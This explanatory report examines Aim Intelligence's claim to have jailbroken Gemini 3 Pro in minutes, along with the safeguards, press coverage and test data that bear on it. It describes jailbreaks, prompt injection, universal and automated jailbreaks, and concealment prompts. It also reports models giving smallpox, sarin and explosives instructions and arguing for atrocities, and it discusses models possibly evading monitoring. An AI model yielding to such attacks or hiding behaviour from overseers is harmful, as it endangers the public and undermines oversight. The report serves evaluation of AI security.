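# Aim Intelligence's claim to have jailbroken Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes, November 2025

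## Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards and the company that tested them

Gemini 3 Pro is a large language model that Google released on 18 November 2025. Soon afterwards Aim Intelligence, a young security company in Seoul, said it had got past the model's protections in five minutes. The claim's significance depends on what those protections were and what Google had already conceded about them.

### Jailbreaks and safeguards

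A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to give answers its developer trained or set it to refuse. Any user can type one into a chatbot without breaking into the developer's computers, and often without technical skill. According to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), researchers and frequent users have publicly documented thousands of jailbreaks.

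Prompt injection is a related attack that people often confuse with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model may follow them when the user asks for a summary. Rapid7, a security company, considers this the more dangerous form of prompt injection for AI agents. The US standards agency NIST has a broad definition in its glossary entry *prompt injection*, which covers any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. *Jailbreak Prompts*, by PurpleSec, notes that both NIST and the security project OWASP classify jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection. Keeping the two terms separate is helpful here because Google's launch post mentioned prompt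 injection but not jailbreaks, while Aim Intelligence announced a jailbreak.

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to keep a model from giving harmful answers to harmful requests. The innermost layer is refusal training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for the answers they prefer (reinforcement learning), including refusals of dangerous requests. The model learns a strong tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned topics to check, so a request in an unfamiliar form can fall outside what the training covered.

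The next safeguard is filters, separate programs that check the user's message before the model answers, or the model's answer before the user sees it. Because filters run outside the model, a prompt that defeats the model's training does not automatically defeat them. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists safety filters alongside "conditional system instructions", which steer the model's output in certain situations.

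The last layer is account monitoring, in which Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse after a product launches. OpenAI told NBC News that it might ban a user who repeatedly asks questions that seem designed to cause harm, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described layers of safeguards that could include alerting an employee or the police. Monitoring does little to stop the first bad answer. It works against people who need many attempts or come back for more, but a tester who finishes in a few minutes leaves very little activity to detect.

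Engineers call the combination defence-in-depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting it so that one failed safeguard does less damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* illustrates it with the usual picture of Swiss cheese slices, each covering the holes in the others. Google offers Gemini 3 Pro through its consumer app, its search engine and several services for developers, and it describes safety filtering as a product-level measure. The same question may therefore meet different filters in different products, so a report of a jailbreak is hard to interpret unless it names the product.

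Developers look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it, which is called red-teaming. Testers do this either with the owner's permission or on their own initiative.

### What Google published at the launch

The *Gemini 3 Pro* page in the research group Epoch AI's model database ranks the model first of the 147 the group tracked on the day of release. It has since dropped to 55th of 240. Google added the model to its search engine on the first day, which it had not done with any earlier Gemini, and the Gemini app alone had more than 650 million monthly users, so any weakness in the model's safeguards affected a mass product from the start.

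Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced the model in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. In the same post, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, called it "our most secure model yet" and said it had gone through the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any Google model to date. They said it flattered users less, resisted prompt injection better and was better protected against misuse for cyberattacks. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, contrasted these claims with the previous year, when security experts had shared many examples of prompt injection working on Gemini.

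Google was more modest in the model card, which reports a model's tests, limits and safety results at release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names two main risks. The model may get worse over long conversations, and it has a "jailbreak vulnerability" that is "improved compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro but still an open research problem". So Google never claimed that Gemini 3 Pro would resist every jailbreak. A single success by an outsider would not contradict anything it had published, though a very easy or very general jailbreak might still have embarrassed it.

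In the model card, Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro in automated checks of whether text answers broke its content policies. Lower appears to be better here, since Google reports an overall gain in safety. The equivalent scores rose slightly for languages other than English (0.2 points) and for questions about images (3.1 points), and Google's reviewers judged nearly all of the losses to be false alarms or not egregious. These checks cover content ranging from hate speech to bad medical advice and are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get. Specialist teams from outside the development group also attacked the model by hand. They found similar or better safety than in 2.5 Pro and "no egregious concerns", but Google did not publish their success rate, meaning the share of jailbreak attempts that produced an answer graders judged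 harmful.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that Gemini 3 Pro does not reach the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Safety Framework is the company's policy that names dangerous capability levels and sets out what the company must do when a model nears them. For these weapons, the framework focuses on uplift, which is how much a model's answers increase a person's ability to cause harm compared with what that person could find without it. A model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

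Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly over Google's previous best on LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, but showed no significant change on a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting in virology. Its answers to open-ended questions were mostly accurate, but they added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need. Experts then worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, comparing what they could get from the model with what was already online. In the biological and chemical scenarios, the model mostly saved them time. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but close to what is already online.

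Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Those who examined chemical and biological risks found that the model might save time for technically trained people but had minimal and sometimes negative value for less trained people. Those who examined radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four steps on their scale. Google does not name these testers in its report. In the launch post, it mentions early access for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and assessments by the firms Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but does not say which subjects any of them tested. The outside testers worked on an earlier version of the model. Google considered that version similar enough to the final one and ran only limited further weapons tests on the released version.

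Stronger evidence was due from a randomised trial that Panoplia Laboratories was running to test whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and partly paid for it. Google took the preliminary results into account but published no figures from the trial, and the Gemini model in it was 2.5 Pro, not 3 Pro.

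According to the report, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for these weapons, the point at which Google looks more closely, and for a while Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it beat Deep Think on LAB-Bench. But Google had revised the framework in September 2025, and it describes the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be right, but because the two models were judged by different standards, the results are not evidence of a fall in capability.

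Google kept safeguards for these subjects anyway, as a precaution. It counts an answer as a violation if the answer "helps with attacks in a concrete way", and allows answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. Whether a reply about a dangerous agent shows a jailbreak therefore depends on how specific it is. Red teams inside and outside the company test the safeguards against both jailbreaks that work on a single question and universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a field. Google did not report how often either kind succeeded.

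### Aim Intelligence in late 2025

Aim Intelligence was little more than a year old. The company gives July 2024 as its founding date in a job advertisement, though the company history in its *Our Mission* begins a few months earlier. Its co-founders are Sangyoon Yu (also spelled Yoo), the chief executive, and Haon Park, the chief technology officer. Both have ties to Seoul National University. Park's biography in his slides, *AI Safety & Security* (2025), lists a top prize for red-teaming an unreleased Anthropic model.

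The company had three products. AIM Red automatically attacks a customer's AI system and reports the weaknesses, AIM Guard filters a model's inputs and outputs, and AIM Supervisor monitors the decisions of AI agents. The company's website now lists its products under the names Stinger and Starfort. In August, WOWTALE (2025), a news site for Korean startups, reported that customers included Woori Bank and the card company KB Kookmin Card, and that a new investment round had brought total funding to about $1.42 million. The company put its annualised revenue after a year at more than $0.9 million in 4YFN's *Aim Intelligence*, an exhibitor's profile for a startup fair. Its users included more than 15 large Korean companies, according to *AIM Intelligence Showcases AI Security at OpenAI Dev Day* (2025), a press release that TechIntelPro carried on 19 November, the day after the Gemini launch.

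Aim Intelligence's *Inside ACL 2025's "Triple Threat" to Unsafe AI* (2025) announces three papers at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, with co-authors from universities including Stanford and KAIST and from Amazon's cloud division. Two of the papers, *One-Shot is Enough* and *sudo rm -rf agentic_security*, are about attacks, and the third, *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, is about defence. The company had also found weaknesses in closed models through Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws to the developer. It clearly had the skill to jailbreak a new model and knew how private reporting works.

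Aim Intelligence also sells both the attack and the protection against it, which WOWTALE (2026) later described as "spear and shield", and every publicised jailbreak of a famous model advertises both. This commercial interest is normal in computer security and doesn't suggest that a particular finding is false, but it does justify asking for the details. For example, the company's profile for the technology fair GITEX credits AIM Red with "proven 100% success rates on leading LLMs" and the filter AIM Guard with "99% prevention". Neither number means much without the number of attempts, how the answers were graded and, for the filter, which attacks it faced.

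### Two precedents from 2025

Announcements like the one about Gemini 3 Pro were already common. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and within a day at least three groups said they had jailbroken it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. One of them, the security firm NeuralTrust, obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages. OpenAI responded that it was continually improving its safeguards. The demonstration showed that the model's refusals could fail on its first day, but it was weak evidence of danger, since how to make a Molotov cocktail is widely known and the instructions must have given an attacker almost no extra help.

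In October, NBC News reported how often a single jailbreak prompt worked on several OpenAI models, in tests that took longer than Aim Intelligence's. The prompt worked in 93% of attempts on o4-mini and 49% on GPT-5-mini, the smaller model that ChatGPT switches users to when they reach their usage limit. It worked 243 times out of 250 on two models that anyone can download, where a developer has far less control over safeguards. GPT-5 itself refused all 20 times. Claude, Llama, Grok and the version of Gemini available then also declined to answer the questions about weapons, although resisting one jailbreak prompt is weak evidence that a model would resist others.

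NBC News sent OpenAI its findings but did not publish the prompt, because OpenAI did not seem to have fixed the problem in several of the models. It did publish which models it tested and how often the prompt worked. It also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to read ten of the answers about biological weapons. Batalis found that many individual steps looked correct, but that they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together as a complete set of instructions.

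## What was claimed, how it spread and what Google said

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 after what Fortune (2025) described as weeks of social media hype, so people were already interested in the model when the story of its failure appeared. Within the next thirteen days, Aim Intelligence tested the model and Maeil Business Newspaper, a South Korean business daily, reported the result. The main English-language accounts are all based on that report. They don't date the test or reproduce the Korean text, so some of the differences between them may come from translation.

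### The claims

The most detailed English account is Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (1 December 2025), which reports that the researchers got past Google's protections in five minutes. The Technology Express' *Researchers Jailbreak Gemini 3 Pro in Minutes, Raising Safety Alarms* describes their strategies as "non-invasive" and "prompt-based", which suggests that they wrote prompts rather than breaking into Google's systems.

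It is unclear whether Aim Intelligence started the five minutes with nothing or with a method it had already developed on other models. The company attacks models professionally, and according to its GITEX profile, its automated tool has 309,000 attack patterns. Google would have reason to worry in both cases, because people can share a working method, but only a jailbreak that started with nothing would suggest that an unprepared person could do the same.

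The team then asked for instructions for making the smallpox virus. Android Authority reports that the model provided many detailed steps, which the team described as "viable". This is the most serious claim and the hardest to check. A software company cannot lawfully test such instructions, so "viable" can only mean that the answer looked workable to whoever read it. Judging that properly takes a virologist, and none of the main accounts mentions one. An answer like those in Google's launch tests, mostly accurate but short on practical detail, could easily look viable to a security engineer, so Google's finding and the team's description could both be honest accounts of similar text.

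The team also used Gemini's coding features to build a website that explained how to make the nerve agent sarin and homemade explosives. If those instructions were real, the team had bypassed Gemini's safeguards on a biological, a chemical and a conventional weapon, in two different formats. That would make it less likely that they had simply found one badly guarded question. It is unclear from the accounts whether one method produced all of these answers, which would be close to a universal jailbreak, or whether the team had to find a new approach each time.

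The researchers also asked the model for a satirical presentation about its own security failure, and it produced a slide deck called "Excused Stupid Gemini 3". Nearly every retelling includes the deck, and The Technology Express treated it as further evidence of how thoroughly the jailbreak had worked. It is weak evidence, because a user could probably get a presentation mocking a Google product without a jailbreak, and such a presentation wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

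Finally, Aim Intelligence claimed that the problem is not specific to Gemini and that new models are advancing too quickly for safety measures to keep up. A short test of one model can't establish a trend across the industry. That would require running the same attacks on older and newer models and comparing the results.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Notebookcheck's *Gemini 3 Pro explains how to make bioweapons and explosives* and Android Magazine (2025) covered the story on 2 December. Agarwal's *Google's Gemini 3 gets jailbroken in 5 minutes* (2025) summarised it for the news app Inshorts on 4 December, and Business Today published *Gemini 3 gets jailbroken in minutes, teaches how to make smallpox virus* (2025) on 5 December. Other outlets also reported the claims, and several details changed as the story spread.

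The most consequential change was in how outlets described the smallpox answer. Android Authority put "viable" in quotation marks and attributed it to the team. Android Magazine gave the team's word as "practical", which may be another translation of the same Korean term. Notebookcheck called the instructions "accurate and practical", attributing this to the Korean report. Business Today dropped the quotation marks and the attribution to the team, and stated as fact that the model provided "viable, detailed instructions". This was within four days, and nobody new had looked at the answer to check the company's opinion of its own result.

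Android Authority garbled the sarin claim within a single article. The body of the story describes a website with instructions for making sarin, but the summary at the top refers to "code for sarin gas", although the code was for the website. Business Today repeated the summary's phrase and left out the website, so its readers could not tell what the code was. Agarwal kept the website but mentioned instructions for pipe bombs, not sarin, and wrote only that the site "could disseminate" such information. This weaker claim would hold even if the page had suitable headings and very little under them.

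Android Authority, Business Today and VOI's *Gemini 3 Broken In Minutes, Security Experts Warn Of Serious Risks* all describe a jailbreak that took five minutes of work, not one that came five minutes after Gemini 3 Pro's release. *Google Gemini 3 jailbreak issue revealed* does too, though it comes close to suggesting the second reading by putting "shortly after its release" in one sentence and "in just five minutes" in the next. The working time reflects, at least roughly, how much resistance the testers met, while the time between a release and the first jailbreak mostly reflects how eager outside testers are.

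The same article went further than the others in describing the damage, saying the attack had disabled the model's firewall and "all of the model's security protocols". That is wrong, because a jailbreak gets an answer past the safeguards in one conversation and leaves them running for everyone else. The claims also contain no information about account monitoring.

It is unclear what Aim Intelligence meant by concealment, because press reports describe it differently. Android Authority reported that newer models "also try to avoid detection" and that Gemini 3 can use "bypass strategies and concealment prompts". Business Today used nearly the same wording. Taken literally, this means that the model itself was hiding something. Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* combines this reading with another, stating that models can find their way around guardrails, "especially when users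 craft prompts designed to confuse or distract the safety layer". The second half of that sentence describes an ordinary jailbreak, in which a person disguises a request. The Technology Express's account falls between the two. It paraphrases an unnamed researcher as saying that models can create their own ways around restrictions and may write concealment prompts, which could mean that an attacker asks a model to help disguise the next request.

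The mildest reading, that people disguise their requests, describes the familiar problem that refusal training and filters are meant to handle. A model that writes disguises on request makes attackers faster, but it is still following a user's instructions. A model that hid its behaviour from its developer's monitoring on its own initiative would be much more alarming. That would be misalignment, which Google's launch report on the model treats as a separate, exploratory risk area. The retellings contain no example of a model hiding its behaviour in this way. "Prompt" normally refers to what a person types into a model, so the milder readings seem more likely, though the Korean wording might show otherwise.

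Several outlets also included other incidents in their coverage. Android Authority mentioned a report by Which?, a British consumer group, on chatbots giving wrong or dangerous advice. Notebookcheck mentioned an AI teddy bear that answered sexual questions, and The Technology Express mentioned a cyberattack that used a different AI model. None of this is evidence that Gemini 3 Pro gave workable instructions for smallpox, though it may be good reason to worry about AI products in general.

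The number of articles doesn't make the claim more credible either. Notebookcheck pointed out that all the reporting up to then relied on the one Korean article. Agarwal's summary instead credits a LinkedIn post, without saying who wrote it. If the company wrote the post, it would be a more direct source than a newspaper report, but still the company's account of its own work. None of the outlets reported repeating the test or reading the model's answers.

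### What is missing

On 2 December, a day after Android Authority's story, Notebookcheck pointed out that Aim Intelligence had published no paper or technical report, and that there was no transparent information about the prompts, the structure of the experiment or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Notebookcheck concluded that the model's safety could not be judged definitively, but wrote in its headline that Gemini 3 Pro "explains how to make bioweapons and explosives". Gizmochina also noted that the company had released neither the outputs nor the method, and Gizbot said that without the conversations it was hard to tell how realistic the scenario was.

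It is unclear which of Google's products the team used. Gizmochina and Gizbot refer to a "controlled" test environment and Notebookcheck to an internal experiment, but these phrases could describe almost any setup. If the team connected to the model through a developer service, it may have faced different filters from those in the consumer app. The result would then still be a finding about the model's refusal training, but possibly not about the consumer product that headline writers had in mind.

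As far as the reports show, the same team carried out the attack and judged the answers viable. Google distinguishes concrete help with an attack from textbook material, and a long, confident answer about smallpox could be either. Aim Intelligence may have consulted an outside biologist, as NBC News did when it tested OpenAI's models, but the reports don't mention one.

The reports also don't say whether Aim Intelligence told Google before it went to a newspaper. In what is called coordinated disclosure, security researchers report a weakness to the developer before making it public, so that the developer has time to fix it. Aim Intelligence knew the practice from Anthropic's bug bounty. But it is not always obvious where to report flaws of this kind. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 Pro produced detailed hazardous-chemistry “safety curriculum” in Turkish*, a researcher who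 had reported a different problem with the same model asked whether Google had a channel specifically for unsafe content, separate from the one for security vulnerabilities.

### Why the number of attempts matters

The number of attempts the team made is the missing figure that most affects what the result means. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work the tenth. If a jailbreak has a success rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 2%, that chance is 18% for ten attempts, 64% for 50 and 87% for a hundred.

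This changes how much anyone can learn from a single success. Suppose the jailbreak works 2% of the time on a well-protected model and half the time on a poorly protected one. If the team tried once and succeeded, that is strong evidence of poor protection, because success is 25 times as likely with the poorly protected model. If the team tried 50 times and announced that it had got through, the headline would have been the same, but at least one success is practically certain with the poorly protected model and 64% likely with the other. The ratio is then only about 1.6, so the announcement is very weak evidence of which kind of model Google had released.

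The team could have made fifty attempts in five minutes with an automated tool, but not by typing, since that is one attempt every six seconds. Aim Intelligence sells such a tool, but it is unclear from the coverage whether the team used it. Attempts also aren't independent. A skilled tester learns from each refusal, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, while a filter that recognises a family of prompts will block all of them.

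A jailbreak with a low success rate could still do harm. At 2%, an attacker would need 50 attempts on average, which is not many for someone determined to get the answer. But 50 suspicious messages would also give Google's account monitoring something to detect.

In a September 2025 paper, Aim Intelligence's researchers had already reported both the number of successes and the total, 103 out of 230.

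### The case for withholding the details

A working prompt would have let anyone repeat the attack on a product with hundreds of millions of users. Publishing the transcript would have been even worse if the smallpox answer really was viable. NBC News withheld its own prompt so that others couldn't use it. The researcher on Google's forum also refused to post the raw transcript and instead offered Google a heavily redacted case study with no formulas.

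But this argument applies only to the prompts and the answers. Aim Intelligence could have named the product and the date, and given the number of attempts and questions, the qualifications of whoever graded the answers, and when it told Google, if it did. None of that would have helped an attacker, and NBC News had published similar figures while withholding its prompt.

The company could also have shown the full transcripts to someone in confidence. South Korea's national AI safety institute would have been a natural choice, since AIM Intelligence's company history lists a research project for the institute in the last quarter of 2025, the same quarter as the Gemini test. The institute could have said briefly whether the answers were as dangerous as the company believed. It may have done so, but the reports don't mention it.

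AIM Intelligence's company history for that quarter does not list the Gemini test, but this means little because the entries are mostly contracts, partnerships and awards. The research write-ups featured on its main website include one on how false information from a model's tools can mislead it over a conversation, but none on Gemini 3 Pro. The site offers the company's guardrails as protection for commercial services "like ChatGPT and Gemini". The unnamed researcher in The Technology Express suggested a remedy close to that sales pitch: "identifying each model's weak points and aligning them with service policies".

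Gizmochina called on both Google and the researchers to provide clarity, but more of that burden seems to belong to the researchers. Google may never have received the prompts, and a company can't confirm or refute a test it can't repeat. Aim Intelligence had the evidence and chose to make the claim, so it should have been the first to clarify it.

### Google's response

Android Authority asked Google for comment and said it would update its article if Google replied. A copy of the article saved in February 2026 contains no reply from Google. Android Magazine wrote on 2 December that Google had not yet commented. The reports quote no statement from Google about the test or a fix.

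Google's silence has several possible explanations. It may have received the details privately and fixed the weakness without an announcement. It may have looked at the answers and decided that they did not break its rules, or it may have had nothing to examine. Google also had no earlier promise to defend, given its concession in the model card.

Android Authority predicted that safety fixes and stricter rules would probably follow and that Google might withdraw some features. Business Today predicted much the same. These predictions could give the impression that a response was under way, but The Technology Express said that nobody had confirmed any corrective measures. It noted that Google was reportedly placing new limits on free use of Gemini 3 Pro, but said it was unclear whether these were related to the test. Such limits would restrict how often a free user could try a jailbreak but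 would not change what the model refuses to answer.

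## What documented tests showed about such safeguards

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute employs people to jailbreak new models and records how long they take, so its figures are the best comparison for Aim Intelligence's five minutes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk dated 1 December, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's team had jailbroken every model it tried, but that the time needed varied widely. On one model, the team needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Of two models released six months apart, the earlier took about ten minutes, with an already public attack, and the later took more than seven hours. Recent models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours.

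Davies attributed the longer times to deliberate investment. Some companies have added protections, such as dedicated filters, for a narrow set of biological requests and rely on ordinary refusal training for much of the rest. By that standard, a five-minute jailbreak is unremarkable for requests about homemade explosives but surprisingly fast for requests about smallpox.

The five-minute claim is surprising only if Google had made the same investment in safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart with requests about biological misuse, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. An expert needed only ten minutes to get biological answers from a leading system of 2024 or 2025. The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. The report doesn't name those systems,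 and it covers models released up to October 2025, which excludes Gemini 3 Pro.

The institute's task may also have been harder than Aim Intelligence's. The institute measures the time its team takes to find a universal jailbreak that reliably extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Getting a single harmful answer usually takes less work. If Aim Intelligence found a separate trick for each question, five minutes is believable even for a fairly well protected model. If it found one method that worked for everything, its time was half the quickest of these expert times, which would suggest either very weak safeguards or a method the company already had.

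Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *Second Key Update* that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 6.7% chance of success. A quick typist with prepared prompts could make ten attempts in five minutes, or one every 30 seconds. The reported success rate comes from developers' own tests of prompt injection, so it is only a rough guide to jailbreaks.

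In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). Gemini 3 Pro's capability is therefore no reason to expect strong safeguards. Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.65 out of 1 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, against 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.98 for GPT-5, according to figures collected two weeks before the Gemini 3 launch for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). On an easier set of requests, all three scored at least 0.97. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* described Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest system on nearly all general capability tests, but behind other frontier systems on safety.

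These appear to be the latest timings published by the UK AI Security Institute. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. Hours of expert labour may therefore become a less useful measure, because an attacker with such a tool uses computing time instead.

### Gemini 3 Pro's mixed record

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, tested Gemini 3 Pro on a different kind of harm and needed no jailbreak. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people of clearly harmful things, including mass murder, torture and human trafficking, and counted how often they tried. Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35% of cases, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

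The researchers' prompt included some framing that encouraged compliance. When they removed two sentences of it, the rate fell to 75%, still more than double the older model's. The amount of reasoning made a bigger difference. Gemini 3 Pro made the attempt about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on the high one, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models stayed near zero on both. The coverage of Aim Intelligence's test didn't name the reasoning setting, which could change the result several times over.

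The test offers little direct evidence about weapons. A request to argue for an atrocity contains no chemistry or biology, so a filter for weapons information would not be expected to block it. Kowal and colleagues also note that frontier models refuse almost all direct requests for help with a crime. But the test does undermine any assumption that Google's safeguards had improved across the board. At launch, Google reported fewer violations of its content policies in text than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the newer model did far worse on these requests. Google either missed this wide gap or saw it and released the model anyway, so it could have left others.

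The scoreboard of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI models, seems to show otherwise. 0DIN's *Gemini 3* page gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 0.3 out of 10 ("Low Risk"), with a risk of 2.6% and 14 vulnerabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 5.1 ("High Risk"), with a risk of 51% and 275 vulnerabilities. By these figures, Gemini 3 Pro is about twenty times safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each model's risk percentage seems to follow the number of jailbreaks that 0DIN has logged for it, which grows the longer the model has been available. Dividing the percentage by the number of vulnerabilities gives almost exactly the same figure for each model, about 0.19 points per vulnerability. The displayed jailbreaks were also no milder for the newer model, with an average severity of about 2.5 out of 10 for both. The entries for Gemini 3 Pro run only from 21 November to 18 December 2025.

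A low score on this scale is therefore compatible with both FAR.AI's result and Aim Intelligence's claim. 0DIN would not list a jailbreak that nobody submitted to it, and its testers were not trying requests for extreme persuasion. Most of the entries concern illegal drugs rather than weapons. The earliest entry shows that somebody had a working jailbreak within three days of the model's release, although 0DIN rated its severity at only 1.6.

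### Biological answers from Gemini and its competitors

Better evidence that chatbots would answer questions about biological weapons came out in April 2026, when The New York Times published *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Scientists gave the newspaper transcripts of more than a dozen conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Most of the scientists had tested chatbots for AI companies or worked on biosecurity. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and did not publish the dangerous details.

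The case closest to Aim Intelligence's smallpox claim involved Google's Deep Research tool. An anonymous scientist in the American Midwest asked it for a step-by-step protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and it replied with 8,000 words on obtaining and assembling the genetic material. The scientist said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped a malicious person. The article mentions no jailbreak. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who has long warned about such risks, had other conversations in which Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to the cattle industry.

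Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations, which came from an earlier Gemini model, and found that they contained public information and were not harmful. A spokesperson said the company's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus protocol. Google's own product had answered that request at length, which makes a detailed answer about smallpox in November 2025 easier to believe but doesn't confirm one.

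Later measurements are consistent with tighter safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had specialists write 542 biology questions, 398 of which a model should refuse to answer for the general public. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) reports that refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to Gemini 3 Pro, rose by almost 30% between May and July, after Google added refusals at the level of its developer interface. The model answered as many harmless questions as before. A prompt that succeeds one month may therefore fail the next, even on a model of the same name.

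These questions were plain requests, and determined attackers still got past the safeguards. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco had obtained biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%.

Two days later FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of models that defines success more exactly. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find one. The cost was under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000.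 It warns that these figures apply only to the attacks it tried, but the large gap between companies supports the institute's finding that protection depends on investment. In these results, a Gemini model was among the weaker ones eight months after Aim Intelligence's test.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded in WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His point is fair, and it applies even more strongly to the smallpox claim, because a model's answer can break its developer's rules without showing anyone how to do something they couldn't do before.

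### Whether a fluent answer helps anyone

All three companies told The New York Times that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. But Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic", and Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus from instructions and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and reassembling it.

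It takes separate evidence to show that a text is accurate, that it adds to what is already public, and that a particular reader could act on it. Uplift combines the last two. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous answer exists but can't establish whether people in general would do better with the model. Measuring that requires a comparison group, so even a perfectly documented jailbreak by Aim Intelligence would not have settled whether Gemini 3 Pro provides uplift.

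Language models help novices substantially with written and computer-based biology tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

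Most of that advantage disappeared in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This is probably the trial whose early results Google cited at the launch, because the design and timing match. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions, without human guidance, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off.

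Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and there were signs of one. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So AI may have helped somewhat, but a fourfold improvement like the one on screen looks unlikely.

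The participants' experience suggests why. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials for a more demanding task, and novices have trouble spotting such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because watching someone's hands teaches things that text doesn't. The study also tested mid-2025 models, and its participants worked on a virus commonly used in gene therapy, which is much easier to make than smallpox.

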